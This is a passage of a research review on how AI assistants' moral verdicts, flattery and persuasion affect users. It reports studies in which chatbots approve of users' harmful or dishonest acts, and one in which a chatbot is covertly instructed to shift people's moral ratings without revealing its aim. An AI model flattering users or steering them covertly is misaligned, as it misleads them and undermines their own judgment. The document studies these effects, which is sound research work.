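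A flat assertion can also irritate people by criticising them. *Antecedents of reactance to a UV exposure intervention* (2005), a thesis about messages on sun exposure, treats criticism and threats to freedom as separate causes of reactance. It found less support for criticism, possibly because the messages didn't make the criticism obvious enough. A moral verdict would make it more obvious, because telling the seller that the lie is wrong questions how they treat their family, whereas a warning about sunbathing questions only people's prudence.

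Brehm's theory also gives a reason to expect some resistance. The freedoms it covers include attitudes, so a verdict could threaten the seller's freedom to make up their own mind even if it leaves them free to act. A seller who accepts that the lie is wrong can no longer tell it with a clear conscience, but the same is true of any successful moral argument, including a gentle one such as "He's counting on you." If that were enough to make a message controlling, nobody could give moral advice without controlling people. It is more useful to distinguish a reply that gives the seller something to assess from one meant to end the assessment.

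Whether the user asked for a judgment probably matters more than whether the assistant says "I think". Jason asked whether he was wrong to wear the dirty T-shirt, so he has little reason to find a verdict intrusive. The laptop seller asked only for a message. Reactance theory suggests that softer wording should help most in the seller's case, and Reynolds-Tylus notes that qualifiers such as "perhaps" and "maybe" seem less controlling. "I think" might work similarly by leaving room for another opinion. Citing a policy should also help, because it restricts the assistant without challenging the seller's opinion, except with people prone to reactance, who tend to resist rules as such.

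Most of this evidence concerns people's own health, where they may reasonably feel that the risk is theirs to take. Ma and colleagues excluded studies of behaviour that benefits others, such as organ donation, because the motives may differ. The lie to the uncle falls in the excluded group because it affects someone else. The seller might feel less entitled to make the choice, and so less threatened, or might feel guiltier and so angrier.

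An experiment could have an assistant refuse to write a lie to a user's uncle, using one of three wordings: "It's wrong to tell your uncle that", "I think it's wrong to tell your uncle that" or "You mustn't tell your uncle that". Participants would say whether the reply tried to make the decision for them, how angry it made them, and whether they would now send the lie themselves. If the flat assertion did about as well as "I think", developers would have little reason to soften it just to avoid reactance. If it did as badly as "you mustn't", that would suggest that leaving out the command does little to reduce reactance.

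## Telling users that they were right or wrong

Suppose the seller told the uncle that the laptop had died, the uncle then found the listing, and the seller now asks an assistant, "Was I wrong?" The seller is asking the assistant to judge something already done. The seller probably hopes for a particular answer, and the answer may affect whether the seller apologizes to the uncle.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) studied how often chatbots approve of what users have done and how this approval affects users. The paper calls unwarranted approval "social sycophancy", which can occur even when a chatbot disagrees with the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" contradicts them but still flatters them.

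### How often chatbots approve

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three collections of text. They counted a reply as approving if it explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

The first collection contained 3,027 general requests for advice. People approved of the user's action in 39% of cases, and the models' approval rate was 48% higher. The second contained 2,000 posts from *Am I the Asshole* in which the forum had blamed the poster. The models approved in 51% of these cases. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pretending to have sent documents earlier, which is close to the lie about the laptop. The models approved in 47% of these cases.

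The paper's headline figure is that AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, not about one and a half times as often. The figure is roughly the average of increases of 48, 51 and 47 points, and the increase from 0% to 51% can't be expressed in relative terms. If the figure is in percentage points, the models approved in about 87% of the general advice cases where they took a side.

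Models often neither approved nor disapproved, and the rates for the first and third collections leave out those replies. For the typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies about harmful or dishonest acts took an explicit position. The 47% approval rate covers only those 1,432 replies, so the model approved of roughly a tenth of all the acts, which is still too many but much less alarming.

The human approval rate of 0% on the forum posts also reflects how Cheng and colleagues chose them, since they took only posts where the forum had found the poster at fault. Friends might have judged the posters more kindly. In a letter to *Science*, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University similarly argued that people also flatter one another and that online comments may not reflect real social life. In their reply, *Social calibration of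 sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that no single human baseline is perfect. They chose people with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider, and they got similar results with paid online workers.

That seems a reasonable standard for an assistant, though approval rates also depend on how a user asks. The models that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested blamed the narrator much less often when given only the story than when told to give a verdict. Newer models may also flatter less. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

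### What approval and criticism did

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from forum posts in which the community had blamed the poster. They read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community that it was wrong. In the third, people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

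Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after criticism.

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, named source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
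| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. The effects on people's judgments were smaller when they discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because their views were already firm. But a full point is still a large change in how someone sees their own behaviour after one short chat.

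Saying that one is willing to apologise is easier than apologising. Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour by analysing letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. Writing such a letter for an experiment still takes less courage than apologising in person.

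The experiments also can't show whether approval made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure, because they had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues left it out because readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an approving chatbot with a neutral one in a separate study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the approving chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had used the neutral one. Criticism may therefore have caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments. But this study measured different outcomes, and if people take neutral replies as approval, the two chatbots would have similar effects.

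The approving replies were also significantly less likely than the critical ones to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A critical reply to the laptop seller, for example, might describe how the uncle felt when he saw the listing, and that might be enough to prompt an apology without any verdict. So the results don't show whether people deferred to the verdict or responded to a reason they had overlooked. An experimenter could find out by describing the uncle's feelings in every reply and varying only the verdict.

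It is also unclear whether the people who became more willing to apologise should have been. In the imagined conflicts, the forum had blamed the person whose place the participants took, so the critical reply at least agreed with most outsiders. No forum had judged the conflicts that participants recalled from their own lives. Cheng and colleagues asked for conflicts similar to one of four examples, but some participants may still have been mostly in the right. A chatbot that disapproved of them would have been as unreliable as one that approved of everyone. The live chat therefore shows that a chatbot can change people's view of their own conduct, but not that criticism made that view more accurate.

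### Tone, labels and warnings

The experiment with 804 people also varied the tone of the replies, which were either warm, informal and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone had no detectable effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't detectably change the effect of the verdict. Judging by the margins of error on the other results, the experiment could have missed an effect of a few tenths of a point, but the verdict moved people's belief that they were right by about two points.

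The study by Cheng and colleagues is some of the best evidence that an assistant's verdict on a user's behaviour matters much more than how warmly the assistant delivers it. They conclude that changing the style of replies is unlikely to prevent the harm. Their evidence is convincing for warmth, but they didn't compare "you were wrong" with "I think you were wrong". A hedge weakens a claim as well as changing how it sounds, so it could have an effect that warmth doesn't.

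Approval raised people's trust in the adviser's integrity slightly less when the reply was warm, perhaps because warm approval looks more like flattery. This result only just reached statistical significance, so it needs replicating.

In the experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from a person trusted the source more, but approval affected judgments about equally in both groups. Landes and colleagues found much the same pattern when they attributed advice to ChatGPT or a philosopher.

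Approval had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. An unqualified "you were right" could therefore be more dangerous than "I think you were right", since it may sound more like a fact. But Cheng and colleagues only measured how objective the adviser seemed. They didn't vary it, and someone who has just accepted a flattering verdict has a motive to call the adviser objective.

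In a later experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real conflicts with a chatbot. Some saw a warning that it might "agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning made the chatbot seem less objective and less trustworthy, but it didn't reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A label that said only "This chatbot is AI" had no detectable effect. Since a direct warning about flattery didn't reliably protect people, adding "I think" to the flattery probably won't do much either.

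### Whether people come to depend on approval

The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper says that sycophantic AI "promotes dependence", but the experiments measured only whether people wanted to use the same adviser again after one exchange. People can want to return to a good adviser without depending on it. Epistemic dependence takes longer to develop and requires a different test.

The study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues included a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the US. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was approving, neutral or challenging, while a control group used no AI. People generally preferred to seek advice from close friends and family, but this preference was weaker among users of the approving chatbot than among users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale. Users of the approving chatbot were also slightly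 less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

The trial is better evidence that people changed where they look for advice than that their judgment got worse. The difference appeared early and then persisted, whereas growing dependence should have widened it. The approving chatbot also didn't make people detectably more certain of their views or less intellectually humble than the neutral one did. Feeling understood seemed to be what attracted them. But the trial didn't test whether people became worse at judging their own behaviour without the chatbot, which matters most for autonomy.

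### When users ask Claude to judge

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where users asked for moral verdicts. Experiments can't show how often this happens in ordinary life, because they assign people to an assistant. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for three risks: that the AI might distort the user's beliefs about reality, lead them to make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or lead them to act against those values. The ratings describe the potential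 for distortion, since a transcript rarely shows what someone's values were beforehand.

The risk to value judgments is the closest to moral advice. The table gives Anthropic's figures for how common each level was.

| Level | What it looks like | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for a moral opinion but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly asks, and the AI becomes the judge of right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
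| Severe | The user systematically hands moral judgment to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |

Together, these make up about one conversation in 50. Chatbots readily give verdicts when researchers ask for them, but much of Claude's use is for things like programming. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the three risks.

Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at the 7,883 conversations with a moderate or severe rating for value judgments. Claude most often judged people in the user's life, sometimes calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". The next most common judgments were about whether the user had behaved well. Nearly all of these users asked for the verdicts, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few pushed back on the answers. In one group of conversations about family conflicts, users asked whether they were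 selfish or owed a relative something, and some told Claude that it was "better at the moral math".

The rates don't measure how often Claude told someone that they were right or wrong. A conversation in which a user kept asking for verdicts on small matters could get a mild rating even if Claude responded appropriately. But a conversation normally got no rating for this risk if Claude only endorsed a moral judgment the user had already expressed, so much of the flattery that Cheng and colleagues studied wouldn't count. For example, if the seller writes "I was right to sell it online, he'd have done the same" and Claude agrees, Claude is being sycophantic, but the conversation would normally get no rating because, under this scheme, the seller has kept their own values.

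The scheme's instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 also state that "Hedging keeps things lower severity" and that explicit value judgments are more severe. "You may have been a bit unfair to him" would therefore tend to get a lower rating than "You were wrong", even if both had the same effect on the user. It is plausible that hedging reduces severity, but because the scheme assumes this, its ratings can't be evidence that hedged verdicts are safer.

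The ratings are also fairly rough. A person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time. It came within one level 96% of the time, but each scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would also come within one level unless the person had chosen "severe".

### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations rated moderate or severe for any of the three risks got a larger share of thumbs up than conversations in general. This agrees with the experiments, in which people preferred the adviser that approved of them, and with the refusal studies, in which people preferred full help even when they had adopted a harmful motive.

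The ratings don't show that users liked being judged. People choose when to leave feedback and rate the whole conversation, so they may have been grateful for practical help or company. We also can't tell how they would have rated a reply that helped them work out their own view. But if users had found it unpleasant at the time to hand over moral judgment, they would probably have given lower ratings.

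Telling users that they were right creates conflicting incentives for developers. Developers commonly train an assistant by collecting people's preferences between replies, training a second model to predict those preferences, and adjusting the assistant to produce replies that the second model scores highly. If users prefer "you were right" because it's pleasant to hear, the assistant learns to say it more often. Myra Cheng describes the result in Stanford's account of the research (2026): "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong". Users who hear "you were right" more often feel surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise, but they also trust the assistant more, so their ratings don't reveal the problem. A company that wants users to return also has a commercial reason not to fix it.

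Each step is plausible, but the evidence that training strengthens the problem is weaker than the evidence about users. Sharma and colleagues tested one of these preference models, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited bad answers, such as requests to decide something on the user's behalf, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change how often they took over the user's judgment.

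This model didn't reward replies that took over people's judgment as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it didn't discourage them. The program that classified the replies was also inconsistent, sometimes classifying identical advice differently only because one version added something like "but you know best". Companies also train assistants on examples based on written principles, so user ratings are only part of what shapes an assistant.

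Users also differ in whether they prefer an approving assistant. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people talk to unlabelled approving, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with. A small majority (54.6%) chose the approving one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt that it understood them. Those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also cites earlier research in which more agreement didn't always bring more trust. A developer could reduce flattery and keep many of its users, though Meng is probably right that some would find the assistant less empathetic.

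But reducing flattery wouldn't be enough to protect users' autonomy. The critical chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' experiment told people that they had behaved badly, and Sharma and colleagues would also count it as a risk if users regularly sought and accepted such verdicts. Their examples of moderate risk include an assistant that firmly tells a student to follow their parents' wishes and study engineering instead of art. An assistant trained to be blunt could correct the seller's view of the lie but also teach the seller to ask again next time. People might even defer more to an assistant that had shown it was willing to criticise them.

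The two groups of researchers also define a good outcome differently. Cheng and colleagues treat outsiders' judgment as the standard and worry that users will depart from it. Sharma and colleagues hold that values are personal and that people must discover their own, so they worry about an assistant that replaces those values, "however well-intentioned". Neither standard is enough for the laptop case, because the forum can be wrong and a seller who sincerely valued $100 over a promise would be acting authentically by lying. Hills's test is whether the seller can see why the lie was wrong and apply the reason to another case. It avoids both problems, but neither study used it.

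Developers could ask for ratings later, once users have seen how things turned out. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' data sent messages that Claude had drafted and then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have followed their intuition. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values got fewer thumbs up than average, but this is partly circular because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify those conversations. Most users who regret a message probably never return to mention it, so developers would have to ask them.

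Later ratings would still miss people who never realise that the advice was bad. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to rate the conversations highly. If an assistant persuades a seller that the uncle had no right to be upset, the seller may be just as satisfied a month later, even if the two are no longer speaking.

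## Conversations that change moral judgments for weeks

Most experiments on chatbots' moral advice measure people's judgments within minutes of the advice. The laptop seller may agree that lying to the uncle is wrong while reading the reply, but no longer think so by the weekend. Two studies from 2026 therefore questioned people again two weeks later. One also tested whether people notice when a chatbot is steering them.

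### Two chatbots with opposing principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which forbid certain acts whatever the result, and the other from utilitarian ones. In the first of two studies, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Each person had about 49 exchanges with the chatbot in total. Two weeks after that, they judged the 20 dilemmas once more without a chatbot.

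Someone who starts approving of more harmful acts may care more about the outcome or mind the harm less, and counting approvals doesn't show which. Lyu and colleagues separated the two with process dissociation, a method borrowed from memory research. It compares two versions of each dilemma. In an example from *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020), a driver will hit a young mother and her child unless the car swerves. In one version, swerving would kill or seriously injure an old woman, so concern for the outcome is a reason to swerve and reluctance to cause harm is a reason not to. In the other, swerving would hit a group of children, so both are reasons not to swerve.

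Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in nine of the ten dilemmas where both considerations oppose it, and in four of the ten where they conflict. The scores would be:

- Concern for outcomes: 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5
- Rejection of harm: 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8

If the method's assumptions hold, the outcome determines half of this person's answers, and the person rejects harm in 80% of the rest. The scores describe patterns of answers, and Ludwig and colleagues point out that they needn't reflect a commitment to any moral philosophy. For the same reason, *Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling them tendencies to maximise outcomes and to reject harm.

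The table gives the average scores in Lyu and colleagues' first study. They are on a different scale from the example, with one point equal to roughly one standard deviation.

| Chatbot and tendency | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological: rejection of harm | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological: concern for outcomes | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian: rejection of harm | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
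| Utilitarian: concern for outcomes | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the tendency that matched its principles and had no detectable effect on the other tendency. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rejection of harm and 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. About 72% of the increase in rejection of harm and about 81% of the increase in concern for outcomes remained, measured from each group's starting point.

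Lyu and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian influence lasted better, because only the decline in rejection of harm was statistically significant. But the difference between the two declines (0.23 and 0.16 points) could easily be chance.

The study had no group without a chatbot, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between the two chatbots, since everyone answered the dilemmas equally often. It is less clear what persisted, because the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas and people may have repeated answers they remembered giving. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this, and conclude that people had internalised the arguments. New dilemmas would have been a better test because, as Hills argues, someone who has understood a reason should be able to apply it to a case they haven't discussed.

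The outcome score could also rise without any change in values. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reject a sacrifice because they doubt it would work. Talking through the consequences with a chatbot may make the promised outcome more believable.

### From dilemmas to policies

In their second study, Lyu and colleagues had 274 Americans judge the same dilemmas, either with one of the chatbots or alone. Compared with people who worked alone, those who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on rejection of harm and 0.75 lower on concern for outcomes. The utilitarian chatbot raised concern for outcomes by 0.67 standard deviations.

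Everyone then rated 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, such as legal euthanasia, a ban on most private guns, compulsory military service and torture in the interrogation of terrorists. The researchers estimated that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening people's tendency to reject harm, made them less willing to vote for each policy, by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind.

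They propose that people who want to avoid doing wrong prefer to leave things as they are, because introducing a policy is an act and keeping the old one isn't. This would explain why the same chatbot could reduce support for both abortion rights and the death penalty. Researchers could test this by asking some participants about repealing an existing policy, since the same people should oppose the repeal if the explanation is right.

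These 11 results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are indirect effects. Each combines the chatbot's effect on people's rejection of harm with the relationship between rejection of harm and views of the policy. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but couldn't randomly assign the tendency to reject harm, and people who reject harm more strongly may also differ in religion or politics. So a negative indirect effect doesn't establish that people who used the deontological chatbot supported a policy less than those who worked alone. The chatbot also weakened users' concern for outcomes, which may have separately affected their views. Participants rated the policies in the same session, so the study doesn't show whether any effect on those views lasts.

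### A chatbot that pushed ratings towards the middle

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied covert persuasion. They asked 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight events from 1 to 9. In one event, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work, and in another, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. For four events, the chatbot discussed the event and tried to change the rating. For the other four, a neutral chatbot made small talk, for example about whether cats or dogs are better. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated the events a third time.

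The persuasive chatbot had instructions to lower ratings above 5, raise ratings below 5, and choose a direction at random if the rating was exactly 5. It was supposed to use questions and comparisons, without judging the user or revealing which way it was pushing. To lower a rating, it might bring up the person's motives or the pressure they were under. To raise one, it might bring up foreseeable harm or the duties of a role.

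| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Pushed towards a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern as persuasion in both directions. A rating depends partly on passing things, such as someone's mood or how they read the sentence that day, so many of a person's lowest ratings are low partly by chance and tend to rise the next time, while the highest ones tend to fall. The chatbot pushed ratings in the directions they would tend to move anyway. The average for small talk doesn't rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings and starts near the midpoint, where rises and falls can cancel out.

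Teng and colleagues' overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. For the persuasive chatbot, any movement in the intended direction counts as success, but for small talk, rises and falls offset each other.

A supplementary analysis makes a fairer comparison by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below 5. Right after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had tried to change had moved detectably. The difference from the matching small-talk ratings was significant in both directions, though only just for leniency (p = 0.045). People can also remember a rating they gave five minutes earlier, so much regression to the mean is unlikely. The immediate effect is therefore probably real.

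The evidence for an effect after two weeks is much weaker. By then, the high ratings in the small-talk condition had also fallen significantly, without any persuasion. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about where they were after the conversation. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence of persistence, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had narrowed. The paper doesn't report the comparison that matters, which is how much ratings that started on the same side of the midpoint changed from first to last with and without persuasion.

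Neither group's ratings changed significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up two weeks later, although Teng and colleagues also say that the effect grew stronger over that time. They base this claim on effect sizes that don't fit the paper's other statistics. For the push towards strictness, the paper reports an effect of 2.27 standard deviations at follow-up, but in 26 people an effect that large would give a p-value far below the reported 0.008. The numbers do fit if the reported effect sizes are actually the standard deviations of the changes. In that case, the effect was about 0.79 standard deviations right after the conversation and 0.65 at follow-up, so it didn't grow.

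A repeat of the experiment could avoid this problem by randomly choosing whether the chatbot tries to raise or lower each rating. If it tried to raise half of the high ratings and lower the other half, regression to the mean would affect both halves equally, and any difference between them two weeks later would be due to the chatbot.

Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved. These ratings moved less consistently, and the overall difference from small talk had disappeared by the follow-up. Teng and colleagues note that the chatbot was told to change only the immorality ratings. Still, we might expect someone whose values had changed deeply to change their mind about punishment too.

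### How quickly shorter conversations wear off

Larger experiments on contested policies found that the effects of a short conversation faded. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, had 632 Americans either write about legalising the sale of kidneys or talk to a GPT-3.5 chatbot that argued for it. Compared with writing, the conversation moved attitudes by 0.42 standard deviations at first and 0.26 a week later. After seven and 18 weeks, the differences were 0.14 and 0.13 and no longer significant. The initial effect did not clearly depend on whether the chatbot argued from consequences, duties, emotions or a story.

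Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to either no conversation or one with GPT-4o, which argued for transgender rights in terms of each person's own moral values. After adjusting for dropouts and earlier views, the researchers estimated that the conversation raised warmth towards transgender people by about 4 points out of 100. A week later the estimate was about 2 points and could have been due to chance. The effect on agreement with statements about transgender rights faded less, but with only 1,155 people at the follow-up, it was no longer statistically significant either.

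The effects in Lyu and colleagues' study were larger at first and lasted better. Its longer conversations may explain this, since Sheen's participants could reply only three times and Crabtree and colleagues' conversations had about six exchanges. People may also have weaker views about imaginary car accidents than about transgender rights, or may have remembered their answers to the dilemmas. A single remark about the laptop is closer to the short conversations, while bringing moral questions to an assistant every week is more like the long ones.

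### Whether people noticed

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't realise the chatbot was trying to persuade them, but never asked them. They inferred it from ratings after each conversation, in which participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The ratings suggest that the steering didn't put people off, but they are weak evidence about awareness, because someone can notice a chatbot making excuses for the manager and still like it. It's also hard to know what participants meant when they rated how convincing a chatbot was about cats and dogs.

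Researchers could easily test whether participants notice the steering. After the conversation, they could reveal that the chatbot had been trying to either raise or lower the rating, and ask participants which. If participants did no better than chance, they hadn't noticed. That wouldn't be surprising, since people in the first trolley experiment underestimated the influence of advice even when it openly took a side.

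### When the chatbot openly disagrees

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, ChatGPT openly argued against participants' moral judgments. In Japan, 56 younger adults and 74 people aged 65 to 83 judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas. An experimenter then reminded each person of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against it. The person read the argument aloud before judging again.

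About a third of participants reversed their judgment (32% in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma). The figures were 39% and 41% among older adults, and 23% and 32% among younger adults. This age difference could be chance (p = 0.08), although older adults' ratings moved significantly further in the switch dilemma.

No group judged the dilemmas twice without reading a counterargument, so it's unclear whether some of these people would have changed their answer anyway. The scale had no midpoint, so a small move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal. Unsure people may well make such a move when asked again, which could partly explain why people reversed more often when they found a dilemma difficult or, in the switch dilemma, had little confidence in their first answer. Another possible explanation is that advice relieves people of a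 hard choice. Trust in AI didn't predict who reversed, in line with the gap between trust and influence in the experiments on everyday dilemmas.

Older adults who reversed in the footbridge dilemma did worse on nearly all the cognitive tests than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that these participants may have relied on the chatbot's argument to save mental effort. The difference between age groups is harder to interpret, because only 12% of the older adults had used such a chatbot before, compared with 84% of the younger ones. The study also had no follow-up, so it can't show whether the reversals lasted.

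### A stance that is argued but never announced

None of these experiments compared wordings, so they can't show whether "it's wrong" has a more lasting effect than "I think it's wrong". Teng and colleagues' chatbot argued for a moral view without ever stating it, an approach that none of the three wordings covers.

A user may find such a view harder to discount than a verdict the assistant states openly. This is an inference, because no one has compared the two directly. Suppose the seller asks for help telling the uncle that the laptop has died, and the assistant first asks whether the uncle could easily find another one, whether he would want the seller to lose $100, and whether he'd be happier not knowing. Each question is reasonable, but all three favour the lie. A seller who works through them may well decide that the lie is fine and remember this as their own conclusion.

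If the assistant had said "I think it's fine to lie to him", the seller would have known the assistant's opinion and could have discounted it, argued with it or asked for the case against it. Even if the assistant had said "my guidelines don't allow that", the seller would have known that somebody had taken a position on the request. The assistant's questions gave the seller no claim to reject and no obvious reason to look for a second opinion.

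Announcing the view might not protect people much, though. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues found that warning users that a chatbot might flatter them didn't reliably reduce its influence. Leaving out the verdict also helps, because the user gets reasons to weigh instead of a conclusion to adopt. But in the laptop example, the assistant chose reasons from one side and didn't say so. It could fix this by adding what the uncle would lose, or by saying "I lean towards telling him the truth, so check whether I've been fair to the other side."

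An experiment could give all participants the same one-sided considerations but tell only half the participants which view the assistant holds. Two weeks later, participants would judge a new case and say which side they thought the assistant had favored. If the views of those who were told had changed less, that would support the inference.

An assistant can argue this way without covert instructions. Lyu and colleagues worry that any moral principles built into a chatbot could shape users' morals through ordinary conversation, whatever the developer intended. In 2025, OpenAI asked that its models avoid steering users with an agenda. That request would clearly rule out Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which was given an agenda in its instructions. It is harder to apply to a model that leans one way because of its training, since the developer may not have noticed the lean either.

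## Asking questions instead of giving a verdict

An assistant could also withhold its moral verdict and help users reach their own. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) propose software that would question people about their moral judgments, roughly as Socrates questioned his fellow Athenians.

Lara and Deckers arrive at this design by rejecting two others. In the first, people obey a machine that makes moral decisions for them, which Lara and Deckers think would leave people out of practice at making their own. In the second, a user ranks some values and the machine recommends a decision based on them. The user could act on the recommendation without seeing how it follows from those values, and might decide no better than before if the machine stopped working. Hills makes much the same objection to deference.

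The Socratic assistant would not start from any particular list of values. The user proposes an answer, the assistant questions it, and the user decides, so the user "always has the first and the final word".

### A dialogue about the laptop

Lara and Deckers give their assistant six functions. The table has an invented question for each, supposing the seller says, "A little excuse won't hurt him, and I could use the money."

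| What the assistant does | A question for the seller |
|---|---|
| Checks the facts | "How do you know he won't see the listing?" |
| Clarifies words | "What makes an excuse a little one?" |
| Tests the logic | "Would it be all right for him to do the same to you?" |
| Compares the judgment with ethical theories and common opinion | "Many people think a promise still holds when a better offer turns up. Why doesn't yours?" |
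| Looks for conditions that impair judgment | "It's two in the morning. Could this wait until tomorrow?" |
| Helps to carry out the decision | "How do you want to put it to him?" |

Lara and Deckers imagined sensors that would monitor the user's hormones and surroundings, whereas a chatbot would have to ask the user about them. Their sample questions are also blunter, and include "Is this your last reason?" and a repeated "why?".

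*Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, which is about chatbots that make recommendations, argues that dialogue alone doesn't ensure reflection, because people can keep restating what they want at that moment. For example, the seller could answer questions like these with "because I want the $100" five times. The paper proposes making the chatbot more inquisitive, but the seller might then close it.

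The last row of the table raises the harder problem of what the assistant should do if the seller answers every question and still wants to lie. If the user makes the final decision, the assistant should presumably help with the message. If it refuses, it has either reached a verdict or has to cite a rule. Lara and Deckers had in mind people who wonder what to do, but the seller wants something written. The assistant can start the conversation with questions instead of "it's wrong", but they don't settle whether it should write the lie.

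The proposal also rests partly on Lara and Deckers's view that computers can't make moral judgments because they lack emotional sensitivity. They say they know of no computer that is more sensitive to people's moral interests than a deckchair. They wrote this before ChatGPT, and it may seem less obvious now. Their worry that users will lose practice at moral reasoning doesn't depend on this view, since even a perfectly wise machine could leave its users unable to make moral decisions alone.

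### Questions about faulty logic

Some evidence that questions help people reason comes from a test of logic. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements were logically valid. They compared no help, an AI that explained what was right or wrong with the reasoning, and an AI that turned the same kind of information into a question. The AI was always correct. People recognised flawed statements significantly more often with the questions than with the explanations or no help. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before deciding.

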